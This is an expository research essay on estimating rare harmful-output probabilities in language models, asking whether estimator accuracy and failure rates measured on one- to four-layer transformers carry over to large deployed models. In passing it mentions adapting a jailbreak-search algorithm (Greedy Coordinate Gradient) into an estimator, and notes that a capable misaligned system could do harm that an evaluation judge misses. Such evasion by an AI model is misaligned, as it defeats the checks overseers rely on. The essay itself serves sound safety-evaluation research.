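# Whether rare-failure rates measured in small language models predict those of large deployed models

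## What would have to carry over from a small model to a large one

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers mostly succeed in training these models to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for a crime. Some remaining failures are so rare that an ordinary test may never show one, but they can still occur in use because people send language models billions of requests a day. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, adds that inputs that hardly ever occur in training can become common in use, especially if an attacker picks them.

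Researchers have therefore built indirect methods for estimating the probability of a rare failure. For failures that depend on a random input, they have checked these methods against known answers mainly on tiny transformers (the standard neural-network design for language) with one to four layers. Deployed models are vastly larger. Whether the small models are a guide to the large ones depends on what one hopes will carry over, and there are several possibilities.

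### The target event

A failure needs an exact definition before it can have a probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a distribution that supplies inputs x, a model M that turns each input into an output, and a rule C that returns 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure is then Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. A failure defined this exactly is called a target event, and low probability estimation is the task of estimating its probability when it is too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. In the paper's experiments, the target event is that the model gives one particular token, such as "tree", the highest score after a string of random tokens. The rule can also be much more complex. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a definite event if a second model, called a judge,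 is asked whether the code contains bugs and every final YES counts as a failure.

Finding one failure is weak evidence of how often a model fails. Red-teamers, who attack models to expose weaknesses, need only one input that works. Suppose they find a prompt that makes each of two models reveal a password. Out of 10¹² equally likely prompts, it may be the only one that works on the first model and one of a million that work on the second. The red-teamers would see the same result in both models, although the failure probabilities would be 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) distinguishes searching for failures from measuring their total probability.

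### What counting can exclude

Direct sampling, the obvious way to measure a probability, means running the unmodified model many times and counting target events. It is the best method for common failures, but when the count is zero it gives only an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

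Two thousand runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.15%. A failure with a true rate of one in a million would not appear in such a test 99.8% of the time, but it would occur about 1,000 times over a billion uses. Ruling out that rate by counting takes three million runs without a failure. Measuring it to within about 10% takes about 100 million runs, enough to collect a hundred failures.

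Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight published test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would complete a test of that size with no failures 81% of the time. Real test sets are even weaker because their writers produce families of prompts from shared templates, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's approximate correction reduces 2,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 590, which loosens the bound to about 0.5%. More computing makes it possible to measure rarer outcomes, but a limit remains. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, drew 4.2 million completions from a small story-writing model and still had no samples of many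 of the most extreme outcomes.

### Indirect estimates and how they go wrong

Importance sampling gets around the shortage by drawing samples from a proposal distribution that makes the event common. It corrects for this by counting each failure in proportion to its importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal distribution.

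If a model fails on half of all prompts that contain a certain odd string, and one prompt in a million contains it, the true probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Direct sampling would take two million runs, on average, to find one failure. If we instead sample from a proposal distribution in which half the prompts contain the string, each of those prompts has a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 contain the string and about 250 fail, so the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the true probability.

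The accuracy of the estimate depends on the proposal. Suppose the same model also fails on every prompt of another type, which the tester does not know about. This type makes up one in 100,000 of the original prompts and one in 10,000 of the proposal's, so the true probability of failure is now about 10⁻⁵. In nine tests out of ten, the 1,000 draws include no prompt of the unknown type, and the estimate stays near 5 × 10⁻⁷, about twenty times too low. In the tenth, one such prompt appears with a weight of 0.1 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. These errors cancel over many tests, but not for someone who runs the test only once. Hilton warns of this problem in *Low probability estimation*, noting that a proposal concentrated on a tiny part of the failing inputs produces enormous weights. If the search finds no failing input at all, the estimator returns exactly zero,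 which is called zero collapse.

Other methods don't require a search. As a model processes an input, its layers produce vectors called activations, and the final vector determines the scores for the next token. In activation-based estimation, researchers record the activations for tens of thousands of ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target event happens. This requires no example of the failure, but the fitted distribution must be accurate far into the tails, where there is little or no data.

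Researchers check these estimators against a reference probability that they take as true, usually obtained by direct sampling with much more compute. Bias is the systematic part of the error, which remains however many samples are added. Run-to-run variance is the spread among repeated estimates for the same event. Cross-event dispersion is how much the error, measured in powers of ten, varies between target events. For example, five estimates for one token can agree closely but all be about ten times too high, while five estimates for another token agree just as closely but are all about a hundred times too low.

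Parulekar and Liu found that estimates from two activation-based methods on the small models typically varied between runs by a factor of 1.3 at most. The error varied far more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors from about 4 to more than 1,000. Getting the same answer from repeated runs is therefore no sign that the answer is right. An estimator's error profile consists of its bias, run-to-run variance, cross-event dispersion and frequency of zero collapse. A steady bias does little harm, since one can divide it out. Dispersion is worse, because each event needs its own correction, which one can find only with a reference probability.

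### Random inputs and random completions

Randomness can come from the choice of input or from the model's sampling of tokens. Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, draw the input at random and have the model always take its top-scoring token ("temperature 0"), so each input always yields the same output. Dorman and colleagues instead fix the prompt and have the model draw each token according to its probability ("temperature 1"), so one prompt yields many completions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

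Mathematically, there is little difference between randomness in the prompts and randomness in the completions. Hilton remarks that a model with random completions can be treated as a deterministic model that receives a few extra random bits with its input. Either way, the overall failure rate is the average chance of failure across prompts. But very different models can have the same average. In one model, every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful completion. In a second, one prompt in a million gets a harmful completion every time and the rest never do. Someone who samples completions of a single fixed prompt would measure 10⁻⁶ in the first model and almost certainly zero in the second. Someone who samples random prompts at temperature 0 would measure 10⁻⁶ in the second model and presumably zero in the first, where the top-scoring tokens form a harmless answer.

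The two views can differ widely in real models. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 completions per request at temperature 1, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

The estimators also differ. Importance sampling changes the prompts when the inputs are random, and changes the model that writes the answer when the completions are random. The activation-based methods above rely on a single vector that determines whether the event happens. Such a vector exists when the event depends on one next token, but not when it depends on a judge's reading of a whole answer several hundred tokens long. Good results for completions on an eight-billion-parameter model therefore don't show whether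 the random-input methods work at that size, and vice versa.

### What counts as the same failure

A comparison of failure rates between a small and a large model has to hold fixed everything else that affects the rate. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on how testers try to elicit the harm, how they score it and how they sample, as well as on the model. For the purpose of comparing rates, two models have the same failure if they are tested with the same event definition, input distribution, decoding rule (how the model turns scores into tokens) and judge.

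The wording of requests, the decoding method and the judge can each outweigh the effect of model size. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests without any deliberate trickery. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Decoding can change which model looks safer. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, each give harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When each request is sampled 10,000 times, Llama gives at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Their judge gives each answer one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, they would be measuring the probability of a different event.

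The same definition of a failure can measure different things in two models. "The top token is 'tree'" means the same thing in both only if they share a vocabulary. This is one reason to compare models within a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), data and training recipe. A judge may also treat weak and strong models unequally. When Angell and colleagues measure hallucination, they count an answer as a hallucination only if the judge also finds it coherent, so a weak model could look safer because it rambles. They also caution that a capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge misses.

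### Three claims in one question

The hope that failure rates from small models will predict those of large deployed ones combines three claims:

1. The estimator carries over: its error profile is the same in small and large models.
2. The rate carries over: the rate of a failure in a small model predicts the rate of the same failure in a large one. Prediction need not mean equality. A rate that fell tenfold with every tenfold increase in parameters would do.
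3. The test carries over: a rate measured in tests holds in deployment, where real users write the prompts.

An estimation method can work on both a small model and a large one even when their failure rates differ. Angell and colleagues found that, across five models, importance sampling with 1,000 completions per request generally agreed with direct sampling with 10,000. But at temperature 0, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 16.6% of the requests, compared with 1.6% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. So even if the method is reliable on both models, the larger one's rate can't be inferred from the smaller one's. A rate for one phrasing of a request also wouldn't hold for users who phrase it differently. This example only illustrates the point, because the method could generally agree with direct sampling and still make different errors on different models, and the two Llama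 models differ in more than size.

Even if a failure is equally rare in a small and a large model, different kinds of input may cause it, which affects both how well a method estimates the rate and how often the failure occurs in deployment. Suppose a particular output token has the highest score with probability 10⁻⁷ in both models. In the small one, each input token raises or lowers that score separately, so a search that rates tokens one at a time finds failing inputs. In the large one, the output token scores highest only when two particular words occur together, so the same search finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. If real users often type those two words together, the deployed rate will also be far above 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton observed a milder version of this estimation problem. They chose targets with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in every model, so the events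 were about equally rare across models. The search that treats tokens separately still did better on the smaller models, while one that allows for combinations did better on the larger ones.

The test can carry over from a small model to a large one even if the failure rate and importance sampling do not. If a company draws 100,000 prompts at random from its own traffic, runs its large model on them with the settings its customers get, and counts 100 failures, the measured failure rate is 0.1%. That rate should hold next week if the traffic stays the same. It doesn't depend on whether a smaller model fails ten times as often, or on whether importance sampling works on both models.

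What has to carry over depends on how the small model is used. If researchers measure a failure rate in a small model and extrapolate it to a deployed large one, the rate and the test must carry over. The estimator's accuracy is a smaller concern, because brute-force sampling can check it on the small model. If researchers instead check an estimator on small models and then run it on the large one, the estimator and the test must carry over, but the two models' failure rates can differ by any amount. The second plan seems safer, but checking the estimator on the large model would take billions of runs for the rarest events, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that whether their method's error profile persists "at modern scale is untested".

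## The small-transformer benchmark and how errors are scored

Nearly all the evidence on error profiles for random inputs comes from one benchmark. Wu and Hilton built it in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Parulekar and Liu reused it in July 2026 to test a new estimator and a new way of scoring. The benchmark's models are small enough to run billions of times each, so researchers can obtain reference probabilities even for very rare events.

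### Models, inputs and targets

The benchmark has three transformers, with one, two and four layers. All three have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and activations that are vectors of 512 numbers. They were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and CodeParrot, a collection of Python code. Nanda's *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code* provides the four-layer model as a 254-megabyte file, which is roughly 60 million parameters at four bytes each. About 49 million of those parameters are in the two tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to scores, and these tables are the same size in all three models. The layers have only about 13 million parameters in the largest model and about 3 million in the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small for a current model, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest of the three.

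Each of the eight input distributions generates random strings of a fixed length by drawing the token at each position independently, using probabilities set for that position. "Hex" produces hexadecimal characters, such as "aa5acbf6aad4688131f9". "Caps" starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with capital letters and punctuation. "English" produces English words, but because they are drawn independently, the result reads like "is invent School not found from cm". Independence also means that the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and this product is needed to calculate the weights in importance sampling.

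For each setting (one model with one input distribution), Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those whose reference probability of getting the top score was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so the 24 settings contain 5,926 targets.

An estimator may use about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that much computation, direct sampling would miss a target of probability 10⁻⁵ slightly more than half the time and would find one of probability 10⁻⁹ in about one attempt out of 15,000. The comparisons repeatedly include two activation-based methods, Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) and Parulekar and Liu's gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS). GA-AMLS also starts from 2¹⁶ runs, but then takes three to seven times as long per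 target as the search methods and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, so comparisons that involve it do not hold computing time equal. To avoid tailoring GA-AMLS to the test, Parulekar and Liu developed it on four of the distributions and ran it on the other four only after its design was final.

### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference probabilities come from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs in each of 24 settings, or about 100 billion runs in total. Every run has exactly one top-scoring token, so the same runs supply counts for the whole vocabulary. The rarest targets still appear only a handful of times. An event of probability p occurs about 2³² × p times per setting, and this count typically varies by about its square root, so the relative standard error of the reference probability is about 1/√(2³² × p).

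| True probability | Expected hits in 2³² runs | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% |

This noise is too small to explain the estimators' errors. For the rarest targets it is about 0.19 powers of ten, while the errors of the activation-based methods vary between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Even at the low end of that range, reference noise would make up only about a tenth of the variance. Because of it, though, we can learn very little from a twofold error on a single target near 10⁻⁹.

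The cut-off at 10⁻⁹ also biases the benchmark slightly, because a token needs at least five hits to qualify. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets about two hits on average, but about 7% of the time it gets five or more. It then enters the benchmark with a reference probability more than twice its true probability, so a perfectly accurate estimator appears to underestimate it.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

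An estimate of 10⁻⁸ is badly wrong if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, whereas an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is nearly right if the truth is 10⁻⁵. Squared error gives the nearly right estimate a penalty about 12,000 times larger, because it depends on the absolute gap. Wu and Hilton therefore use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the reference probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

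A correct estimate has a loss of zero. For a tenfold overestimate, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. For a tenfold underestimate, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, nearly five times as much. The gap widens with larger errors, to a loss of 3.6 for a hundredfold overestimate and 94.4 for a hundredfold underestimate. This asymmetry suits safety work if overlooking a real failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

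Squaring the error in powers of ten would also make the score depend only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, but it would favour the wrong estimate under uncertainty. Suppose that, given the evidence, a failure's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. Over a billion uses, we should expect the average of 1,000 and 10 failures, which is 505, or a probability of 5.05 × 10⁻⁷. The expected Itakura–Saito loss is lowest at exactly that estimate, which makes it a proper scoring rule, whereas the expected squared error in powers of ten is lowest at 10⁻⁷, which implies only 100 failures.

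### A correction that needs the answers

The Itakura–Saito loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, and search-based estimators often return exactly zero. A single zero among 256 targets would give a method an infinite average loss. Wu and Hilton avoid this by replacing each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it, which turns a zero into b, a small positive number. They choose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each combination of method, model and input distribution. To keep a target from influencing its own correction, they score each target using constants fitted to all the others.

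Besides removing zeros, the correction can remove large systematic errors. Suppose an estimator returns 10⁻⁵ for events of probability 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ for events of probability 10⁻⁷, and 10⁻⁷ for events of probability 10⁻⁹. Its estimates for the rarest events are 100 times too high. With a = 10⁵, b = 0 and c = 2, the correction makes all of its estimates exactly right, so it earns a perfect score.

The correction also helps a method that returns only zeros, because it gives that method the score of the best constant guess. For targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, that guess is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its average loss is about 2.4. The Alignment Research Center therefore treats the best constant's score as the performance of direct sampling. The correction removes steady bias and any bias that changes smoothly with rarity, and it greatly reduces the penalty for zero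 collapse. The remaining error is mostly cross-event dispersion.

Fitting the constants requires reference probabilities for a couple of hundred rare events in the model being studied. Nobody has those for a large deployed model, and anyone who did would have much less need of an estimator. Parulekar and Liu make this objection themselves. They chose the settings of GA-AMLS on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure with modest compute. One could partly avoid the problem by fitting a correction to such common events in a large model too, but the correction would then have to hold for events thousands of times rarer. Whether a correction could instead be borrowed from a small model is still an open question.

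The correction can affect which method comes out ahead. Wu and Hilton applied it and found that both of their search methods beat QLD. Parulekar and Liu did not apply it and found QLD well ahead of both, largely because the searches so often returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made its results worse, so the scoring doesn't account for the whole reversal.

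### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu leave the estimates alone and change the loss. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss accumulates a penalty along the number line between the reference probability p and the estimate q. With the letters as above (their paper swaps them), it is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

At each point t, the penalty is the distance from p times a weight that is largest near zero. Parulekar and Liu then multiply the result by p^(α−2), so that, apart from the effect of the small shift ε, only the ratio of p to q matters. The exponent α sets how much an underestimate costs compared with an overestimate by the same factor. These are the losses for a tenfold error when ε is zero:

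| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.405 | Half the squared relative error |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Symmetric |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | The Itakura–Saito loss |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | Low end of the range suggested for audits of catastrophic risk |

The choice of α can change which method has the lower loss. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD has the lower loss on all three, because its estimates tend to be too high and the penalty for overestimating is now mild. Judging which method is more accurate therefore requires deciding how much worse it is to underestimate a failure rate than to overestimate it.

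The shift ε caps the weight at ε^(−α), which keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Without the shift, the weight t^(−α) would be infinite at t = 0, and so would the total penalty for any α of 1 or more. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is small enough that it changes the penalty for errors of up to tenfold by at most 5%. The penalty for an estimate of zero is then about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, about 330 if it is 10⁻⁷ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

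These penalties depend on ε, which the evaluator picks. If ε were a hundred times larger, the penalty for estimating zero for an event of probability 10⁻⁷ would be about 30 instead of 330. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. At α = 1.5, the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD came out the same every time, but the losses of the search methods fell steeply as ε grew. The absolute scores of these methods are therefore a poor measure of how harmful an estimate of zero would be in practice.

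The finite penalty for an estimate of zero also caps the penalty for any underestimate, and the cap is low for the rarest events. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, a thousandfold overestimate incurs a penalty of about 59 and a thousandfold underestimate only about 26, even though α = 1.5 is supposed to be the symmetric setting. This asymmetry would hardly matter if all errors were tenfold or less, but the dispersion is up to three powers of ten, so some errors are much larger.

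### Dropping the noisiest targets

About 22% of the targets have references based on fewer than 20 hits, and 34% have fewer than 50. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons without them. On the two-layer model, the result at α = 1.5 changes sides. With the targets from all eight distributions pooled, the average losses that follow from their figures are:

| Model | Method | All targets | At least 20 hits | At least 50 hits |
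|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | QLD | 67 | 45 | 37 |
| One layer | GA-AMLS | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Two layers | QLD | 53 | 38 | 31 |
| Two layers | GA-AMLS | 40 | 45 | 51 |
| Four layers | QLD | 47 | 34 | 27 |
| Four layers | GA-AMLS | 21 | 22 | 23 |

GA-AMLS stays clearly ahead on the one-layer model, but its lead on the four-layer model nearly disappears. Its advantage is greatest for the rarest events, and noise in the references explains only part of this. On targets with 50 to 200 hits, whose references are accurate to within about 14%, it still beats QLD on all three models. It also stays ahead after the filtering if the average gives extra weight to rarer events.

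The low ceiling on the penalty for underestimates may be another part of the reason. Dropping the rarest targets removes the least reliable references, but it also removes the events for which a severe underestimate is penalized least, and GA-AMLS severely underestimates more often than QLD does. The ceiling can't explain everything, because GA-AMLS also beats QLD on all three models when the score is squared error in powers of ten, which has no ceiling, though that result includes the noisy targets. I would be reluctant to infer any trend with model size from differences that depend this much on the scoring.

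### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark's strings lack the grammar, the topic and often the long preceding conversation that make words in real prompts depend heavily on each other. The Alignment Research Center suggests generating the inputs with a second language model instead. QLD could run on those inputs unchanged because it needs only samples, but the search methods would need adapting.

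The failures are also much simpler than the more serious ones, which involve long answers or plans that a model carries out over many steps. As the Alignment Research Center points out, a developer who feared a particular token could easily block it with a filter. Some newer methods estimate the probability of rare generated text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on small and large models, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) deals with rare continuations of a fixed input. Neither measures the benchmark's kind of event. The benchmark also always takes the top-scoring token, so it does not count a token that comes a close second, although a deployed system that samples at temperature 1 would produce that token often.

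The three models have had no safety training. A token is rare in the benchmark because random strings seldom lead to it, whereas a harmful answer may be rare in a deployed model because the developer trained the model not to give it. The inputs that still produce a harmful answer could be very different from random strings, such as an unusual phrasing that the training missed. An estimator that works well for the first kind of rarity might not work for the second, and the benchmark has no data on whether it would.

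Parulekar and Liu caution that the error profile of GA-AMLS is untested at modern scale, and that the heavy-tailed distribution it fits to the activations may not be adequate there. They therefore treat rare failures of large models as motivation for their work and don't claim to have measured them. The benchmark also provides little of a trend to extrapolate from. Its models differ only in depth, by a factor of four, and their activations all have 512 dimensions, so they provide no evidence on how the estimators behave with thousands of dimensions.

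## Searching for inputs that cause the failure

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that makes the failure common, but nobody knows in advance which random strings lead a model to give a certain token the top score. Wu and Hilton search for such strings using the model's gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the target token's score. Their two gradient-based estimators, ITGIS and MHIS, need a separate search for each target. On the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured 72 seconds per target for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS, compared with 1.33 seconds for the activation-based QLD.

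### ITGIS: reweighting each position separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how likely each token is at each position but keeps the positions independent of each other. If the original distribution gives token xᵢ the probability pᵢ(xᵢ) at position i, the proposal gives it

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ) / T)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities at each position must still add up to one. The gradient score sᵢ(xᵢ) approximates how much token xᵢ at position i raises the target's score. T is a temperature, unrelated to the one used in decoding, that controls how far the proposal departs from the original distribution. At a very high T the two are nearly identical, and at a very low T the proposal produces almost nothing but the string of highest-scoring tokens.

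Writing Mₜ(x) for the score that the model gives target t after input x, the gradient score is

sᵢ(xᵢ) = average of [∇Mₜ(x′)]ᵢ,ₓᵢ over inputs x′ drawn from q

The search represents each token as a list of 48,262 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. One backward pass through the network then gives a linear prediction of how every possible token replacement at every position would change the target's score.

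The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so ITGIS starts with all scores at zero and draws a first batch of 256 inputs from the original distribution. The average gradient over that batch gives the first scores, which define the proposal for the second batch, and so on for 256 batches. To keep the scores steady, ITGIS averages the gradients of all batches so far, weighting each batch 10% less than the one after it.

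The importance weight of an input is the product of pᵢ(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ) over all positions. For each batch, ITGIS adds up the weights of the inputs on which the model outputs the target and divides by 256. It then averages these estimates over all batches. Since each batch's proposal depends only on earlier batches, the expected value of each estimate is the true probability, and so is the expected value of the average.

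The weakness of ITGIS is that it considers tokens one at a time. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target output that scores high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose each of these positions has 1,000 equally likely tokens, so the model produces the target on one input in 1,000. No single token makes the target more likely by itself. If the proposal put nearly all its probability on "cat" in both positions, nearly every draw would be a match, but "cat cat" makes up only one in a million of the original inputs. After weighting, the estimate would be about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too low, and the run would show no sign of the error.

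### MHIS: walking through whole inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x) / T)

so a string becomes more likely if the model actually gives the target a high score after it, however the tokens combine to produce that score. Sampling from this distribution directly would require the score of every possible string. MHIS instead uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that in the long run visits each string as often as q prescribes. Each step changes at most one token:

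1. Pick a position i at random.
2. Compute the gradient g of the target's score at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token x′ᵢ with probability proportional to pᵢ(x′ᵢ) · exp(g(x′ᵢ)/T).
4. Accept the new string x′ with probability min(1, r), and otherwise stay at x.

Here r = q(x′)φ(x|x′) / [q(x)φ(x′|x)], and φ(x′|x) is the probability that steps 1 to 3 lead from x to x′. The unknown scale of q cancels out of r. Wu and Hilton adapted their method of choosing replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards. They note that any red-teaming method can be turned into an importance sampling estimator this way if one can compute the weights.

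MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each and keeps the next 2,048, which gives 65,536 strings. The weights still require the scale of q, which MHIS estimates from the same strings. The estimate of the failure rate is then a weighted share of failures among these strings. It is the sum of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over the strings on which the target wins, divided by the same sum over all the strings.

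Such a ratio is exactly right on average only in the limit of a very long walk, and it can be too low or too high. The estimate is 0 if the walk never reaches a failing string, and 1 if it visits only failing strings, even if failures are rare. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that when the sample is too small, there is always some event for which a ratio of this kind very probably equals exactly 1. A walk can also get stuck. In the example of matching tokens, going from "cat cat" to "dog dog" takes two changes, and the string in between has a low score.

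### The ranking reverses with depth

On average, ITGIS is more accurate on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions, scored in three ways. Wu and Hilton computed the first two scores after applying their correction, which uses the known answers. Parulekar and Liu computed the third on uncorrected estimates.

| Loss | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
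|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito | ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Itakura–Saito | MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Squared log error | ITGIS | 2.22 | 3.23 | 4.04 |
| Squared log error | MHIS | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.81 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |

Wu and Hilton believe that larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and more often respond to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. Results on the "icl" input distribution fit this explanation well. Its strings look like "A for American R for Return … R for", which a model that has learned to copy would continue with "Return". The target then depends on the combination of a certain word early in the string and the matching letter at the end. From the one-layer model to the four-layer model, the Itakura–Saito loss of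 ITGIS on these strings rises from 0.80 to 2.30, nearly as bad as the 2.50 of the best constant guess, while the loss of MHIS falls from 1.23 to 0.55.

The temperatures Wu and Hilton chose suggest the same thing. For each setting, they tried nine values of T between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on more common tokens. For ITGIS on the icl strings, the best value was 0.45 with the one-layer model and 3.34 with the four-layer model. On hexadecimal strings with the four-layer model, it was 5, the highest value they tried. Gradient scores have little influence on the proposal at high temperatures, so the scores were apparently of little use in that last case.

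English words show the opposite pattern, with MHIS ahead at one layer (0.70 against 1.45) and ITGIS ahead at four (0.99 against 1.31). From one layer to four, the gap between the methods shifts towards MHIS on five of the eight distributions and towards ITGIS on three, one of them only barely. The average shift is 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.39 counting only variation between distributions. The reversal could therefore partly reflect which distributions Wu and Hilton chose.

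Extrapolating from this to a deployed model would be rash. Each depth has only one trained model, so a peculiarity of one model would look like an effect of depth. The agreement between the three losses is little extra evidence, because they are all computed for the same two methods on the same three models. If the Itakura–Saito loss of ITGIS kept rising by 0.28 with each doubling of depth, it would reach the level of a constant guess at about 23 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. But three points are too few to show whether the rise continues, levels off or depends on something other than depth. The loss of MHIS rises and then falls, so it has no trend to extend. The advantage of MHIS at four layers could also disappear in models where a failure depends on many tokens at once, since a walk that changes one token at a time might never find the right combination.

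### Why an unbiased estimator can return zero

Suppose the target wins on a fraction h of the strings that a proposal produces. If n independent draws include no such string, the estimate is exactly zero. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use the probability of this outcome:

P(estimate = 0) = (1 − h)ⁿ

With 65,536 draws and h = 10⁻⁶, about 94% of runs return zero. The estimator is still unbiased, since its average over infinitely many runs equals the true probability. If that probability is 10⁻⁷, the other 6% of runs return about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ on average, about sixteen times the true value.

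In this example, the proposal makes the failure ten times as common, but that still isn't common enough. A proposal can also make the failure rarer, for instance if the gradients are misleading. Beh and colleagues prove that if h is much smaller than the original probability, there are sample sizes at which direct sampling works but importance sampling doesn't.

Finding no failures in a search is also much weaker evidence that failures are rare than finding none by direct sampling. After a search, the 3/n bound applies only to h, and the failure could be common among inputs that the proposal hardly ever produces.

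The uncorrected losses in the table show roughly how much the zeros matter on the benchmark, which the correction mostly hides. With Parulekar and Liu's settings, an estimator that always returned zero would have an average loss of about 720 if the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The real targets are not spread quite so evenly, but ITGIS's loss of 707 on the four-layer model is roughly what one would get without running the model at all.

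Finding some failing inputs is necessary for a reliable estimate but not sufficient. Beh and colleagues derive an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true probability of failure. For a failing input drawn at random from the failures under the original distribution, the importance weight divided by that probability must almost always be much smaller than the number of draws. In the earlier example, prompts of the type the tester did not know about had a weight of 0.1, and the true probability was about 10⁻⁵. The ratio was therefore about 10,000, but the tester made only 1,000 draws. The estimate was unreliable even though about 250 of those draws were failures of the known kind.

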